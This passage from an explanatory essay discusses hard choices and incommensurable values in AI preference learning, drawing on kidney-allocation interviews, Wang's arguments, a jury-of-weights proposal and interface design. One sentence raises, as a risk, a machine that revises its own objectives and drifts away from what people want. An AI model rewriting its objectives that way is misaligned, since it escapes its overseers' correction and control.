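The main reply is that the participant is merely uncertain. One of the patients has the stronger claim, or their claims are equal, but she can't tell which. Suppose that, as far as she knows, A's score could be anything from one point below B's to one point above it. An extra year of life for A makes the range 0.9 points below to 1.1 points above, and she still can't tell who should get the kidney. Step 5 is then true only because of what she doesn't know, and step 6 doesn't follow.

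Wang answers that Sartre's student could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still have found the choice hard. The difficulty therefore needn't come from missing facts, but there could still be a correct way to weigh the two that he is uncertain about. Wang calls the uncertainty view a minority position among philosophers and rejects it, but doesn't try to refute it in the paper.

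Four people interviewed were uncertain about the facts, saying they needed more information about the patients to make a firm judgement. A better description could end their hesitation. If someone still can't choose after learning everything she wants to know, either she is unsure of the right weights or no right weights exist, and the kidney data don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether a machine can recognise a hard choice

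Wang argues that AI systems that optimise can't recognise hard choices. If they add up weighted scores, one option always comes out better or the two come out equal. If they list the Pareto-optimal options, the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. For example, Patient A would still be Pareto-optimal against a rival who gained 40 more years of life, because A has a dependent and has waited longer. A measure of how undecided the program is doesn't help either, because equality and ignorance can produce the same reading.

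Language models, by contrast, can describe a choice as hard. Wang doubts that they are weighing anything when they do, and says that no study has shown they can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives language models the kind of kidney dilemma that makes people hesitate, but a model's hesitation is as ambiguous as a person's.

Wang suggests using several sets of weights instead of one as a possible remedy. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. The program ranks one option above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights, and otherwise reports that the choice is hard.

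Suppose the participant thinks any value from 0.6 to 1.0 points for a dependent is reasonable. Patient A then scores between 2.1 and 2.5, while B scores 2.3, so the jury is split. With an extra year of life, A scores between 2.2 and 2.6, and the jury is still split, as the small-improvement argument requires. With three extra years, A scores at least 2.4 and wins unanimously.

This looks like the set of possible weights in minimax regret, but minimax regret discards every weight that contradicts an answer. If all the weights are permissible, making the participant choose between A and B would discard accurate information about her. The jury also requires her to give a range for each weight, and people who can't state a precise weight may not find its limits any easier to state. Wang presents the idea as a concept and hasn't tested it.

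Wang sees three ways to proceed once a machine recognises a hard choice. It can hand the choice to a person, as Chang recommends, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. A self-driving car can't wait for its passenger to deliberate about every manoeuvre. Picking at random suits the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona better than the one facing Sartre's student. A machine that rewrites its objectives could drift away from what people want, and Wang doesn't decide whether anyone should build one. In the kidney interviews, most participants thought AI could be useful, but 17 of the 20 urged caution and considerable human oversight.

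### Preferences or norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly, as Wang discusses, that AI systems should not take preferences as their ultimate target, because people sometimes have no preferences that could reveal what they value. The systems should instead follow norms suited to their role. A kidney allocation system, for example, would try to do what a fair allocator ought to do, which may differ from what any particular person would choose.

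The interviews offer some support for this. Almost everyone said, without being asked, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part, and gave fairness as the reason. The parents who distrusted their own sympathy for other parents were also separating what they preferred from what ought to count.

But norms conflict just as preferences do. "Give the kidney to whoever will benefit most" favours patient B, and "give it to whoever has waited longest" favours patient A. Both rules are reasonable for an allocator, so someone still has to weigh them. Wang makes this objection and adds that relying less on ordinary people's preferences tends to mean relying more on experts, which is less democratic. A defender of preferences can also say that the parents' distrust was a preference about their preferences, which the assembly method would take into account. This reply doesn't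 justify inferring values directly from choices, though, because those choices showed no sign of the distrust.

### A button for "I cannot compare these"

These disagreements lead to different interfaces. Someone building a utility function would say that a person who can't compare two patients has given the program too little information. On this view, the interface should ask narrower questions, such as about two patients who differ only in dependents and waiting time, then show her the resulting weights and let her correct them. It doesn't need the button, because the weighted sum will eventually produce an answer.

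If a user is merely uncertain which goal matters more, the interface should let her say so and ask what else she would like to know. It could also repeat the question on another day. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions for grave decisions where the questions are likely to be difficult, although people then have to answer them more than once.

If some options are incommensurable, the button is essential, and the program must not record a press as a tie. If it did, one extra year of life for either patient would break the tie and decide who gets the kidney. The program should keep a range of weights and pass the case to a person or to a tie-breaking rule that people agreed on beforehand. The two patients have a preference even when the person answering does not, and they have reason to object if the outcome depends on her mood that morning.

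On the view that norms should guide the machine, people would first tell the interface which attributes must never count and which rules a fair allocator should follow. They would then test those rules by choosing between patients.

Wang is sceptical about offering "incommensurable" as an answer in surveys, because distinguishing it from indifference and uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. A program could avoid the technical term and ask two easier questions after someone presses the button: "Would one more year of life for patient A settle it?" and "Is there anything else you would need to know?" A yes to the first means the patients were close to equal for her, and a yes to the second means she is missing facts. If she says no to both, the program should stop trying to infer a weight from this pair, whichever philosophical account is right.

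Because people tend to avoid trade-offs, some will press the button to escape a choice they could have made, and the program would then lose useful answers about close cases. Boerstler and colleagues, citing *Indecision Modeling* (2020), suggest that programs could model indecision explicitly, so that a refusal to choose would count as evidence that the options are close or hard to compare. A designer would still need to check how often people who press the button give a firm, stable answer when it isn't there.
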